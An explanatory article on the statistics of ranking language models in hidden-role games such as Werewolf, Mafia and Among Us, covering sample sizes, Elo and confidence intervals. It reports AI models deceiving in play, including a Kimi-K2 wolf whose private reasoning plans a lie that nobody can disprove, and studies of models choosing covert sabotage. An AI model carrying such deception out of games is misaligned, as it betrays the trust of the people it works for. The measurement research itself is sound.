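# How many games are needed to rank language models on deception and detection

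## Hidden-role games and what a ranking of them measures

In a hidden-role game, a secret, informed minority must deceive an uninformed majority that tries to identify it. The familiar examples are Werewolf and Mafia, which are nearly identical party games. Blood on the Clocktower and the video game Among Us are others. Researchers now run these games with large language models as the players, sometimes thousands of times, and publish the results as rankings. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

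Such a ranking would be useful for safety research. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf as a test of whether a model can detect manipulation in others and, in the same games, as a way to probe the model's own capacity for deception with nothing real at stake. How far to trust the ranking depends partly on how many games it is based on. But the number needed can't be determined without specifying what the games are meant to measure, and a win at Werewolf is evidence about several things at once.

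### A game of Werewolf from start to finish

Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site, runs Game Arena, a public platform where models compete. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the platform's rules for Werewolf. The eight players are two Werewolves, one Seer, one Doctor and four Villagers. Everyone except the Werewolves is on the village team. The Werewolves know each other's identities, while the other players know only their own roles. Each player is a language model with a pseudonym. On a player's turn, software sends the model the rules, its role, a log of what it has seen so far and a task. The model returns private reasoning and one public action.

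The game opens at night. The Doctor picks a player to protect, but can't pick itself or the same player two nights in a row. The Seer picks a player and learns that player's role. The Werewolves vote on a victim, and if they disagree, nobody dies. In the morning, a moderator program announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote one after another on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves and their role becomes public. If there is a tie, nobody leaves. Then the next night begins. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win once there are as many of them as other players.

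Suppose the Werewolves kill a Villager on the first night, leaving seven players. The Seer has found a Werewolf and tells everyone, but the accused player claims to be the real Seer, and the village exiles the actual Seer. A second night kill reduces the remaining six players to five, two of them Werewolves. If the village then exiles another of its own, two Werewolves face two other players and the village loses. Whichever way the game goes, if the Doctor saves nobody and no vote ties, the village gets at most three exile votes and must use two of them to exile Werewolves.

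### What one result mixes together

Every member of a side gets the same result, dead or alive. Game Arena prompts models to put team victory above their own survival, which makes sense as a rule of play because a Villager may need to sacrifice itself to expose a Werewolf. But shared results make individual skill harder to measure, since the Seer in the example above did everything right and is still recorded as losing.

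A player's chance of winning depends partly on its role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in all eight seats so that both sides were equally skilled, and ran 500 games under each of several rule sets. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 56.7% under the adjusted rules that Game Arena adopted. Two equally good models will therefore show different records if one happens to draw more Werewolf seats.

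The other players affect a liar's score at least as much. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) use a small version of Mafia in which only three players talk: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. Claude Opus 4.1 as mafioso won 57 games of 100 when GPT-4.1 Mini played both other parts, and 15 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini did. Costa and Vicente model the log-odds of a mafia win as v × (m − d), where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at disclosing and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If v is close to zero, the villager votes almost at random, and a superb liar and a hopeless one both win about half their games. Claude Sonnet 4 as villager voted correctly 50.6% of the time.

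Luck also plays a large part, so a Werewolf victory on its own is weak evidence of deception. If the village in the eight-player game exiled a random living player each day instead of voting, and the Doctor saved no one, it would hit a Werewolf on the first day with probability 2/7 and win the game with probability 24/105, or 23%. The Werewolves would win the other 77% of games without needing to speak. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), an early Google study with the same eight roles, simulated 100,000 games in which players exchanged no information, and the village won only 1.2% of them. This figure is probably lower because the study's rules require a majority to exile a player, and scattered votes seldom produce one. When every simulated villager believed a Seer who announced each Werewolf found, the village won every game.

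### Four quantities that go by the name of skill

The deception score measures how well a model plays on the informed minority, and the detection score measures how well it plays on the uninformed majority. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated 18 models separately on each across 2,054 seven-player games of *Among Us*. Reasoning models scored well above the others as impostors (the game's Werewolves) but did not stand out as crewmates, a difference that a single combined rating would have hidden.

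Both labels slightly overstate what the win counts measure. Impostors in that version of Among Us also win if the clock runs out, and crewmates can win by finishing their chores, so neither rating depends only on talk. Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark called AmongUs-X, with more than 8,700 games and 21 model families, to test whether agents deceive or win through other means. Players report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings. Other studies score the conversation itself. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses an outside model to read Mafia transcripts and guess who the mafia were, while *WOLF* (2025) labels Werewolf players' statements one by one. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define a lie as an intentionally false statement and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage, so an impostor can deceive without lying by steering the discussion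 toward a true but irrelevant fact.

Overall strength is a weighted average of the two scores, so it depends on the weights chosen. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as a Werewolf and 50% on the village side, while model B wins 44% and 57%. With random seating, each model plays a quarter of its games as a Werewolf, so B leads by 53.75% to 52.5%. If the two sides are weighted equally, A leads by 55% to 50.5%. More games would not settle which model is stronger, because the two weightings define overall strength differently.

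Werewolf cannot measure a model's propensity to lie when lying is optional, because the rules assign the deceptive role and playing it requires lying. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-player game in which everyone secretly chooses, before each mission, whether to cooperate or to be a covert saboteur. In over 1,000 games with 12 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% of the time. Yet Claude was the most successful saboteur when it did defect. A model's willingness to deceive apparently does not indicate how well it can, although the evidence on ability is thin. If the models played about equally often, Claude's record as a defector rests on roughly 50 to 70 missions. About nine in ten of those came from two of the ten story settings: a fantasy quest, and a reversed "criminal" scenario in which the alternative to finishing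 the job is going along with undercover police. The results do not show how well Claude would deceive in the hospital or insurance settings, where it practically never tried.

### Who sits with whom

Published rankings seat their models in one of three ways.

| Table design | Seating | Question it answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed tables | Teammates are different models | Does this model help a team of strangers from this pool? | Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, about 31,500 games |
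| Single-model teams | One model plays all of one side, another model all of the other | Whose team of copies wins? | Bailis and colleagues, 10 games per pair |
| Fixed reference opponents | One seat changes hands, known models fill the rest | How well does this model do this job against a set standard? | Costa and Vicente, 100 games per model and reference |

At a mixed table, a better villager is only one of six players on the village side, so its effect on the win rate is small. Detecting such a small effect takes many games, but each game yields a result for all eight players.

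A single-model team magnifies the difference by filling the whole side with the same model, but the result then also depends on how well copies of that model work together, which is not a property of any individual player. The start-up Foaster ranks models this way in six-player Werewolf, and its results page, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, describes two games that show the problem. In one, a Grok 4 wolf falsely claimed to be the Seer, its Grok 4 partner immediately backed the claim, and a wavering villager followed them. In the other, villagers played by Qwen3 noticed that two players kept rushing to defend each other and voting together. They exiled one, and the Witch (a village role with a single dose of poison) killed the other. A Grok 4 wolf partnered with a different model might have neither that advantage nor that weakness.

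Copies of a model also write alike. When GPT-4 played against Gemini 1.5 Pro in Werewolf Arena, Bailis and colleagues observed that players of both models seemed able to spot the difference in style and work out who was on the other team. A detection score from such a game partly measures the ability to tell two writing styles apart, which doesn't help in a game with eight different models. Ranking a model on a team of its copies and ranking it among different models therefore measure different things, and a high rank in one is only indirect evidence about the other.

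Fixed reference opponents make results comparable over time. Costa and Vicente used five reference models, so a new model needs 500 games to get a deception score, and the models already scored don't have to replay theirs. But the results also depend on the references. DeepSeek V3.1 was the best mafioso against three of the five (twice by a single win), and Grok 3 Mini was the best against the other two.

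### The statistical terms, with small examples

The standard error is how far a measured win rate typically falls from the true one because the number of games is limited. For a win rate p over n independent games, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 of 100 games, so its win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With ten games, it would be about 16 points. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many games.

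A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. It is roughly the measured win rate plus or minus two standard errors, which gives 47% to 67% for the 57 wins and 8% to 22% for the 15 wins against Grok 3 Mini. These ranges are far apart, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the games. One of the 100 results is drawn at random, recorded and put back, and this is repeated until there are 100 draws. If the whole procedure is run a thousand times, about 95% of the win counts will fall between 47 and 67. For a single win rate, a formula gives the same answer more directly, but the bootstrap also works for complicated ratings that have no simple formula. Each draw should be a whole game, because the eight players in a game share one outcome and are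 not eight separate pieces of evidence. Resampling old games doesn't show what would have happened with other opponents or another prompt.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose a model's true win rate is 60%, compared with a benchmark of 50% for evenly matched sides. At the usual 5% threshold, a ten-game result is statistically significant only if the model wins at least nine games. That would happen less than 5% of the time, so the test's power to detect the model's advantage is below 5%.

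The Elo scale, which comes from chess, turns win rates into rating points. A gap of D points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) for the higher-rated side:

| Elo gap | 0 | 10 | 35 | 70 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score | 50% | 51.4% | 55% | 60% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

The expected score depends only on the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated 1750 has an expected score of 24% against a player rated 1950, as does a player rated 750 against one rated 950. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo describe this as an expected share of points, which differs from the chance of winning in chess because chess has draws. Werewolf has no draws, so the two are the same. The formula also assumes that evenly matched players each win half their games, but in Game Arena the village won 56.7% of games between such players. That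 advantage is worth about 47 Elo points.

### The number of games depends on the claim

To name the best model, an evaluator has to separate the leader from its closest rivals and can ignore the order of the rest. In Game Arena's Elo version of the Werewolf ranking, first place is 27 points ahead of second, which gives the leader an expected score of about 54% against the runner-up.

Ordering all the models is harder because it takes enough games to separate the closest pair of neighbours. Second and third place in that ranking are 2 points apart, or 50.3% against 49.7%. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so resolving a gap about 13 times smaller takes roughly 180 times as many games. An evaluator could therefore have enough games to name a winner but too few to put the other models in order.

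One game may be enough to show that a model deceives at all, if somebody reads the transcript. In a Foaster game, Kimi-K2, playing as a wolf, accidentally revealed whom the wolves had attacked in the night, then explained the slip by claiming to be the Witch. Its private reasoning includes the plan and the calculation that nobody could immediately disprove the claim. That transcript shows that the model can construct a deliberate lie, but not how often it does so or whether other models do it better. Showing that a model does not deceive takes far more games. A model that lies in one game out of a hundred still has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred games without lying.

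## How many games sampling error alone requires

Sampling error, the gap between a measured win rate and the true one, sets a minimum number of games even when the rules are fair and the prompt and opponents never change. An evaluator can calculate this minimum before play begins.

### One win rate against 50%

The simplest claim is that a model's win rate differs from 50%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calculates the sample size from three choices: the difference d worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false alarm (conventionally 5%), and the power (conventionally 80%).

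Over n games, the measured win rate of an evenly matched model has a standard error of 0.5/√n. It lands more than 1.96 standard errors from 50% only 5% of the time, so a result has to cross that line to count as significant. A model whose true rate sits exactly on the line has an even chance of a measured rate above it, which means a power of only 50%. For 80% power, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors past the line, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

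d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, so n = 2.80² × 0.25/d² ≈ 1.96/d²

Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 785 games, and detecting one of 10 points takes 196.

Evaluators often choose the number of games to get a desired confidence interval width instead. An interval of plus or minus 5 points requires only 384 games, but with that many games, a model with a true 5-point advantage has a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage.

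The same formula gives the smallest difference that an evaluator can detect with n games and 80% power. It is about 1.40/√n, which is 14 percentage points for 100 games and 4.4 for 1,000. The bell curve is a poor approximation at ten games, but an exact binomial calculation shows that the model would need a true win rate of about 92% for the test to have 80% power.

### Two models on separate games

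When two models play separate games, both measured rates contain error and the variances add. Each model then needs 2.80² × 0.5/d² ≈ 3.92/d² games, twice as many as before, so the two together need four times as many. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 games per model, and a 10-point difference takes about 392.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for tests made of questions:

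n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d²

Here σ² is the randomness in a model's answers to the same question, K is the number of times it answers each question, and ω² is how much the gap between the two models' average scores varies from question to question. If each question is a win-or-lose game and the two models play different games, the term in brackets is 0.25 + 0.25 and the formula becomes 3.92/d².

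Two models playing separate games of Werewolf need about 4,360 games each to detect a 3-point difference, more than the minimum of 1,000 questions that Miller suggests for new tests. Miller's example needs only 969 questions for the same difference because the models' answers contain no randomness and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, which brings the bracket down to 1/9. Separate games have neither advantage, but mirrored games, which repeat a deal with the sides swapped, can recover some of the correlation.

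| Elo gap | Win rate, against 50% | Games for one model against 50% | Games per model, two models compared | The same, as one of 28 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,374 | 4,748 | 9,511 |
| 35 | 55% | 785 | 1,570 | 3,145 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 384 | 768 | 1,540 |
| 70 | 60% | 196 | 392 | 786 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 | 200 | 401 |
| 200 | 76% | 29 | 58 | 117 |

The figures use the variance at a 50% win rate, so those in the bottom row are slightly too high. The third column also applies to two models that play each other directly, since one model's win is then the other's loss. On that basis, it would take about 1,300 head-to-head games to confirm the 27-point Elo gap between first and second place in Game Arena's Werewolf ranking, and about 237,000 to confirm the 2-point gap between second and third.

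### Ordering eight models

Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and each pair played its own match, a 5% risk of a false alarm per match would produce 1.4 spurious differences on average, and 76% of tournaments would have at least one. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in the tournament at or below 5% by dividing the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, which gives each pair a threshold of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. A difference must then exceed 3.12 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to count as significant. Since (3.12 + 0.84)² is about twice (1.96 + 0.84)², the required number of games roughly doubles, as the last column of the table shows.

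The total depends on which opponents each model plays. If every model plays its own games against the same reference opponents, those games can be used to compare it with all seven other models, and detecting 5-point gaps takes about 25,000 games across all eight. If each pair plays a separate match and the evaluator compares them using only that match, the total is about 44,000. Rating systems that pool results across matches avoid some of the extra games.

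A plan that corrects for multiple comparisons can still require few participants if it assumes a large effect. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of how well people and models reason about other minds, planned seven comparisons between models and people in one game, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.007. It still called for only about 36 participants per model group because it assumed an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. A win-or-lose result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the equivalent effect in Werewolf would be a 40-percentage-point gap in win rate. A 5-point gap is an eighth of that and would take 64 times as many participants, or about 2,300 per group.

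Even the corrected figures give 80% power only for any single pair. Ranking all eight models requires all seven gaps between neighbours to be significant in the same tournament. If each gap is 5 points and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of confirming all seven, each gap can have a 2.9% chance of being missed. That requires about 5,050 games per model, or 40,000 in all.

Picking the best model takes far fewer games than ranking all of them. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) provides tables for this task. The experimenter chooses a lead d\* and a probability P\*, and the tables give the number of trials needed to pick the true best with probability at least P\* whenever its lead is at least d\*. For eight models, a 5-point lead and an 80% guarantee, a cautious estimate is 724 games per model, about a seventh of the number needed for the full order. This estimate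 allows each of the seven rivals a 2.9% chance of overtaking the true leader by luck. The procedure always selects a winner, even when the top two models are equally good, so its result can't support a claim that the leader is significantly better.

### What random roles cost

These counts include only games in which the model plays a role relevant to the claim. In eight-player Werewolf with two Werewolves, a randomly seated model is a Werewolf in a quarter of its games, so measuring deception takes four times as many games as the table gives. Measuring one model's deception score against a fixed benchmark to within 5 points takes about 3,140 games instead of 785, and comparing two models' scores takes about 6,280 games each. Detection is measured in the other three-quarters of the games, so it takes a third more games than the table gives, or about 1,050 for the fixed benchmark. Measuring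 how a model plays as Seer, a role held by one player in eight, takes eight times as many games as the table gives.

The benchmark for a role should be that role's base rate, which is seldom exactly 50%. This hardly changes the variance, which is 0.245 at a win rate of 43% and 0.25 at 50%. But if the base rate comes from a limited number of games, it has its own sampling error, and the evaluator is comparing two measured rates.

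### Dilution at mixed tables

At a mixed table the model also has teammates, who dilute its effect on the result. Suppose a side's strength is the mean of its k members' strengths, and a side's log-odds of winning equal its strength minus the other side's. The second assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for paired contests, applied here to teams instead of individuals.

A better model might raise a six-player village's win rate from 50% to 60% if it filled all six places. If it filled only one, the log-odds would move a sixth as far and the village would win about 51.7% of its games. Because the number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting the improvement would take 36 times as many games. In general, a game with a village of k different models provides 1/k² as much information about each model as a game with k copies provides about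 the copied model. The mixed game provides information about k models at once, so ranking a whole field takes k times as many games overall.

Suppose that eight models each take one random seat in every game, and the evaluator wants to detect a difference that would be worth 10 points to a full team of copies:

| | Deception score | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members on the side (k) | 2 | 6 |
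| Games with a team of copies, per model | 196 | 196 |
| Games on that side at mixed tables (× k²) | 785 | 7,060 |
| Total games with random roles | 3,140 | 9,420 |
| Total for eight teams of copies, tested separately | 1,570 | 1,570 |

Ranking models on detection takes more games than ranking them on deception, even though a model plays on the village side three times as often. Its five teammates there dilute its effect on the result more than the extra games make up for.

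*Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons* (Huang, Lin and Weng, 2008), which applies its method to bridge partnerships, defines a team's ability as the sum of its members' abilities. Using a sum instead of an average only changes the units if team sizes stay fixed, so one better member still moves the log-odds 1/k as far as k better members would. The paper also proves that line-ups must vary enough for the results to determine individual abilities. If two models always play on the same side, the results can show their combined ability but not each model's share, however many games they play.

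Microsoft Research's TrueSkill system, which rated video game players on Xbox Live, also adds up the skills of teammates. It needs at least 12 games per player to identify a skill level in one-on-one play, 46 with four players a side and 91 with eight. These numbers grow in proportion to k, not k², partly because the baseline is a one-on-one game rather than a team of copies. The calculation also counts bits of information, and each result supplies at most one bit about 2k players. For two teams drawn from n players, the formula is 2k × log₂ n games per player, and n = 50 reproduces all three figures. The calculation assumes that the better side always wins, so it gives a lower bound. In Microsoft's experiments, players needed two to three times as many games.

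Additivity itself is a stronger assumption. The Seer may matter more than an ordinary Villager. If the Seer accounted for half the village's strength, improving the Seer would move the log-odds half as far as improving the whole team, and the factor of 36 would fall to 4, though a model plays the Seer in only one game in eight. Skills may also multiply, as in Costa and Vicente's formula, where neither the liar nor the detective can influence a villager who votes at random. Or the village's strength may depend only on its most gullible member, in which case improving anyone else would not help.

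The evidence from Werewolf does not show how far additivity holds. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated how a side's win rate changes when one model replaces another, averaged over the line-ups in their data. Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. For models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benefit depended on the role and on the model being replaced. An additive model that gives each language model a separate strength for each role would produce the same pattern, and averaging over line-ups hides any differences in how well particular teammates work together.

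The same team also tried to rank pairs of models and found the results inconclusive. Sampling error is a more likely reason than missing data, which the team suggests may have contributed. If every game seated all eight models once, each possible pair would be the two Werewolves in about 1,100 of the 31,472 games, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points between two pairs but nothing much smaller. In the team's table of pair-against-pair comparisons, 368 of the 756 cells were empty, but only 32 of those were empty for lack of games. The other 336 compare two pairs that have a model in common, which the method rules out by definition.

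### The game is the unit of analysis

Counting seats instead of games makes a result look more certain than it is, because everyone at a table shares one outcome. Suppose a village of six copies of a model wins 57 of 100 games. The 95% interval is 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. An analyst who counted seats would report 342 wins out of 600, with an interval of 53% to 61%, and would claim an advantage that the data don't support.

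Shared results also make it harder to compare two models at the same table. With random roles in the eight-player game, the two are on the same side in 57% of games and win or lose together, so only the other 43% help rank them. If one model wins 55% of those, confirming its advantage takes about 1,830 games in total.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, apply the principle to a game where players' results can differ, because each player's payoff depends partly on its own contributions. Six players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target, a lottery decides whether they all lose their savings. Huynh and colleagues treat the game as the unit because the six players share a history and a lottery, and they resample whole games for their confidence intervals. They ran 3,950 games, ten in each of 395 experimental conditions,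 so a claim about one condition has a sample size of ten.

Resampling whole matches also works when a tournament includes several kinds of game. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) covers ten board games with 48 three-player matches each, and each model plays each game 12 times, balanced across seats. The analysis resamples whole matches 5,000 times but keeps the same ten games, so its intervals describe uncertainty about performance on those games. They would have to be wider to cover board games in general.

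When observations come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between any two in the same group, a formula from survey statistics gives the variance of their average as 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations. Teammates' results have ρ = 1, so the factor is m and the extra seats add no information. The formula is more useful for weaker kinds of dependence, such as games that share an opponent, a prompt or a random seed.

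Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real model results. One test used school maths problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.65 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points, and intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the formula predicts that the standard deviation would increase by a factor of 2.8, but it increased by a factor of about 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the baseline score, which was unusually stable because drawing 100 templates from a small pool without repeats covers much of the pool.

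Grouping matters less when the groups resemble one another. In the same study, coding tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04, and limiting 40 tasks to two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The effect of grouping also varied across three question-and-answer tests that Miller analyzed, where accounting for groups made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times larger.

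These studies give no comparable estimate of ρ for games against the same Werewolf opponent, but the opponents clearly mattered in Costa and Vicente's Mafia games. If ρ were 0.1, 100 games against each of five opponents would give as much information about opponents in general as about 46 independent games, and a thousand games against each would barely improve on that. For a claim about those five opponents only, all 500 games count in full.

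Resampling the opponents instead of the games doesn't solve the problem when there are so few opponents. Qiu found that resampling whole software projects gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Intervals that were widened using a value of ρ from earlier results contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time.

### Ten games, and events that never happen

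The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails on small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve for large samples. If a model wins ten games out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, since redrawing from ten wins always gives ten wins. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the methods on simulated tests where they knew the true success rate. Even at 100 observations, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Miller recommends the usual formula, but the disagreement is mainly about sample size. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions and decline to name a cutoff below which it fails.

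One of their recommended replacements is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p that would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning that the two differ by at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error comes from the candidate rate p and not from the observed one, so it doesn't vanish after a perfect record. With an observed rate r and z = 1.96, the limits are:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

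For 7 wins in 10 games, the 95% Wilson interval for the win rate is 40% to 89%, so the model could be worse than its opponent or could beat it almost nine times in ten. The usual normal approximation gives 42% to 98%, and its upper end is too high. For 10 wins in 10 games, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%, which excludes an even match.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats all true win rates as equally likely before the first game. For 7 wins in 10, it runs from 39% to 89%, practically the same as the previous interval. The same calculation gives an 89% probability that the model's true win rate is above 50%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an evenly matched model would win at least 7 of 10 games 17% of the time, and a ranking with dozens of pairs will contain several such results by luck.

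Five games per condition can make significance impossible. If one model wins all five and another loses all five, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.008. With seven or more comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is lower than that, so even this most extreme result would fail. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark in which models play video games, acknowledges this kind of limit for its comparisons between models, which have five runs each. It also compared prompts with and without recent game history across 55 combinations of model and game level, and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. The paper takes this as a hint that memory of recent actions is not the bottleneck, but many combinations had only five to ten runs, so the test could have missed even a large benefit from the history.

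Even if a model never lies in the games observed, those games put an upper limit on how often it lies. If it lies in a share p of its games, the chance of seeing no lie in n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of approximately 3/n, known as the "rule of three". The trade site Process Excellence Network applies the rule to factory testing, where 300 units without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With the same confidence, 300 games without a lie put the lying rate below 1%, while ten such games only put it below about 26% (the rule gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n).

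The behaviour has to be possible in each of the 300 games. If a model could do it only as a Werewolf, getting 300 such games takes about 1,200 games with randomly assigned roles. Playing all 300 with the same prompt and opponents also gives little evidence of how often the model would lie under other conditions.

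## How many games published rankings have used

Published rankings of models in hidden-role games have used from about 100 games to more than 90,000. The total is a poor guide to what a ranking can establish, since 800 games give each model far more play if there are seven models than if there are 55.

In the smallest of them, Werewolf Arena (2024), Bailis and colleagues ran two three-model tournaments, a final between the winners, and some games of each model against itself. Three newer rankings also fill each side with copies of one model. Foaster's ranking uses Werewolf, while Clocktower Radio and Clocktower Bench use Blood on the Clocktower. In that game, a small evil team led by a Demon tries to kill off the good team before the good players vote to execute the Demon, and each player's role has its own special rule. Clocktower Radio is a website that adds games and models over time.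 The podcaster Patel built and ran Clocktower Bench for about $20,000 and presents it in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026).

The other three rankings come from research studies. One is Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's work on Among Us. *MINDGAMES* (2026) covers a competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where teams submitted agents (a model plus the team's own prompts and code) to play Secret Mafia and three other games. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* uses a four-player game in which three players receive the same word and the impostor receives a related one. The players describe their words and vote on who the impostor is.

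| Ranking | Models | Games | Games per model | Design | Smallest detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bailis and colleagues | 6 | 100 | 20 | Single-model teams | 44 points |
| Foaster | 7 | 210 | 60 | Single-model teams | 26 points |
| Patel | 8–20 (assumed) | 386 | 39–97 | Single-model teams | 20–32 points |
| *MINDGAMES*, final stage | 55 | 882 | At least 50 | Mixed tables | 28 points |
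| Clocktower Radio | 25 | 1,322 | 50–192 | Single-model teams, mirrored games | 14–28 points |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | 18 | 2,054 | 228 as impostor (if two per game) | Separate ratings for each side | 13 points |
| Fu | 9 | 90,720 | 10,080 as impostor | One impostor among four players | 2 points |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two models' win rates that the design could detect with 80% power. It is calculated with the formula for separate games (3.92/d² games per model), without correction for multiple comparisons. The games per model for Werewolf Arena exclude self-play and the final. Game Arena, with 31,472 games, would come second to last.

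### Ten games per pair

In Werewolf Arena, Bailis and colleagues had each pair of models play ten games, five with each model as the Werewolves. Foaster kept this format. Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that the number of games limits statistical significance, and they rely on transcripts for much of their comparison. They conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a stronger player than GPT-4, particularly as a villager, but the two models played each other only ten times, so Gemini was on the village side in just five games.

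The check on whether the rules were fair is also weak. Each model played itself five times, and for every model except GPT-3.5, each side won two or three games (40% to 60%). Five games would split this way 62.5% of the time if the sides were evenly matched, and 44% of the time if one side had a 70% chance of winning each game.

The study's figures on Seers also come from small counts. When a GPT-4o Seer exposed a Werewolf, the village believed it 90.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages correspond to 10 out of 11 and 6 out of 11, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.15 by Fisher's exact test).

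Foaster's ranking covers more opponents per model. According to its page, each pair of its seven models played ten matches, so each model played 60 games, 30 on each side. A news report by The Decoder gives ten matches per role, which would mean twenty per pair. But the report's total of 210 games works out to ten for each of the 21 pairs, so Foaster's figure is correct.

Sixty games per model is enough to establish which model came first. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 38 of 60 (63.3%). Their 95% Wilson intervals, 89% to 99% and 51% to 74%, don't overlap. Last place is also fairly secure, since GPT-OSS-120B won only 9 of its 60 games.

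The middle of the table is much less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3, GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2 placed third to sixth, with Elo ratings that span only 58 points. With 60 games per model, the margin of error on the gap between two models is at least 124 points, so the order of all four could change if Foaster ran the tournament again.

Even for GPT-5, the rating is less reliable than the rank. GPT-5 won 97% of its games, but the published Elo ratings imply a win rate of about 87%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the results would reproduce every model's total wins exactly. An Elo system that starts every model at the same rating and updates after each game can still underrate a dominant model after 60 games, which may have happened here.

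Foaster also measured how often the wolves manipulated the village, using smaller samples than for the overall ranking. The Decoder reports that GPT-5's success rate was 93% on both the first and second days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi-K2's from 53% to 30%. Foaster attributes the declines to deception getting harder as information accumulates. But each model played only 30 games as the wolves, and some games may not have reached a second day. If we count each game once per day and treat the two days as separate samples, neither drop is significant (p = 0.21 for Gemini and 0.06 for Kimi). The declines across several models are better evidence of a general trend than of any difference between Gemini and Kimi.

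The page's later profiles of newer models include a version of Kimi-K2 described as colder and more methodical than the original "showman". The two versions have nearly the same rating as wolves, 1172 and 1168. Grok 4 Fast is rated 108 points above Grok 4 as a wolf, but the margin of error on that gap would be about 136 points even if each had played 50 games as a wolf.

### What the published margins of error show

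Clocktower Radio gives a margin of error for every model. Each match consists of two mirrored games, according to its *How It Works*. In an early version of the ranking, Kimi K2.6 was first with a rating of 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches (68 games). That range corresponds to an expected score of 69% to 88% against an average model, rated 1500.

The margin is about as large as sampling theory predicts. For 68 games, the theory predicts at least ±83 points between evenly matched models and about ±95 for a model that wins three-quarters of its games, as Kimi did, because one-sided results give a less precise estimate of the gap. Uncertainty about the opponents' ratings probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

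Clocktower Radio later reached 1,560 games and 27 models, and the top two swapped places. MiMo-V2.5-Pro led with 1737 ± 72, followed by Kimi K2.6 with 1712 ± 73. Kimi's win rate on the evil team had dropped from 74% to 62%, but the 74% came from 34 games and had a 95% interval of 57% to 85%, so the order could have changed without either model getting better or worse.

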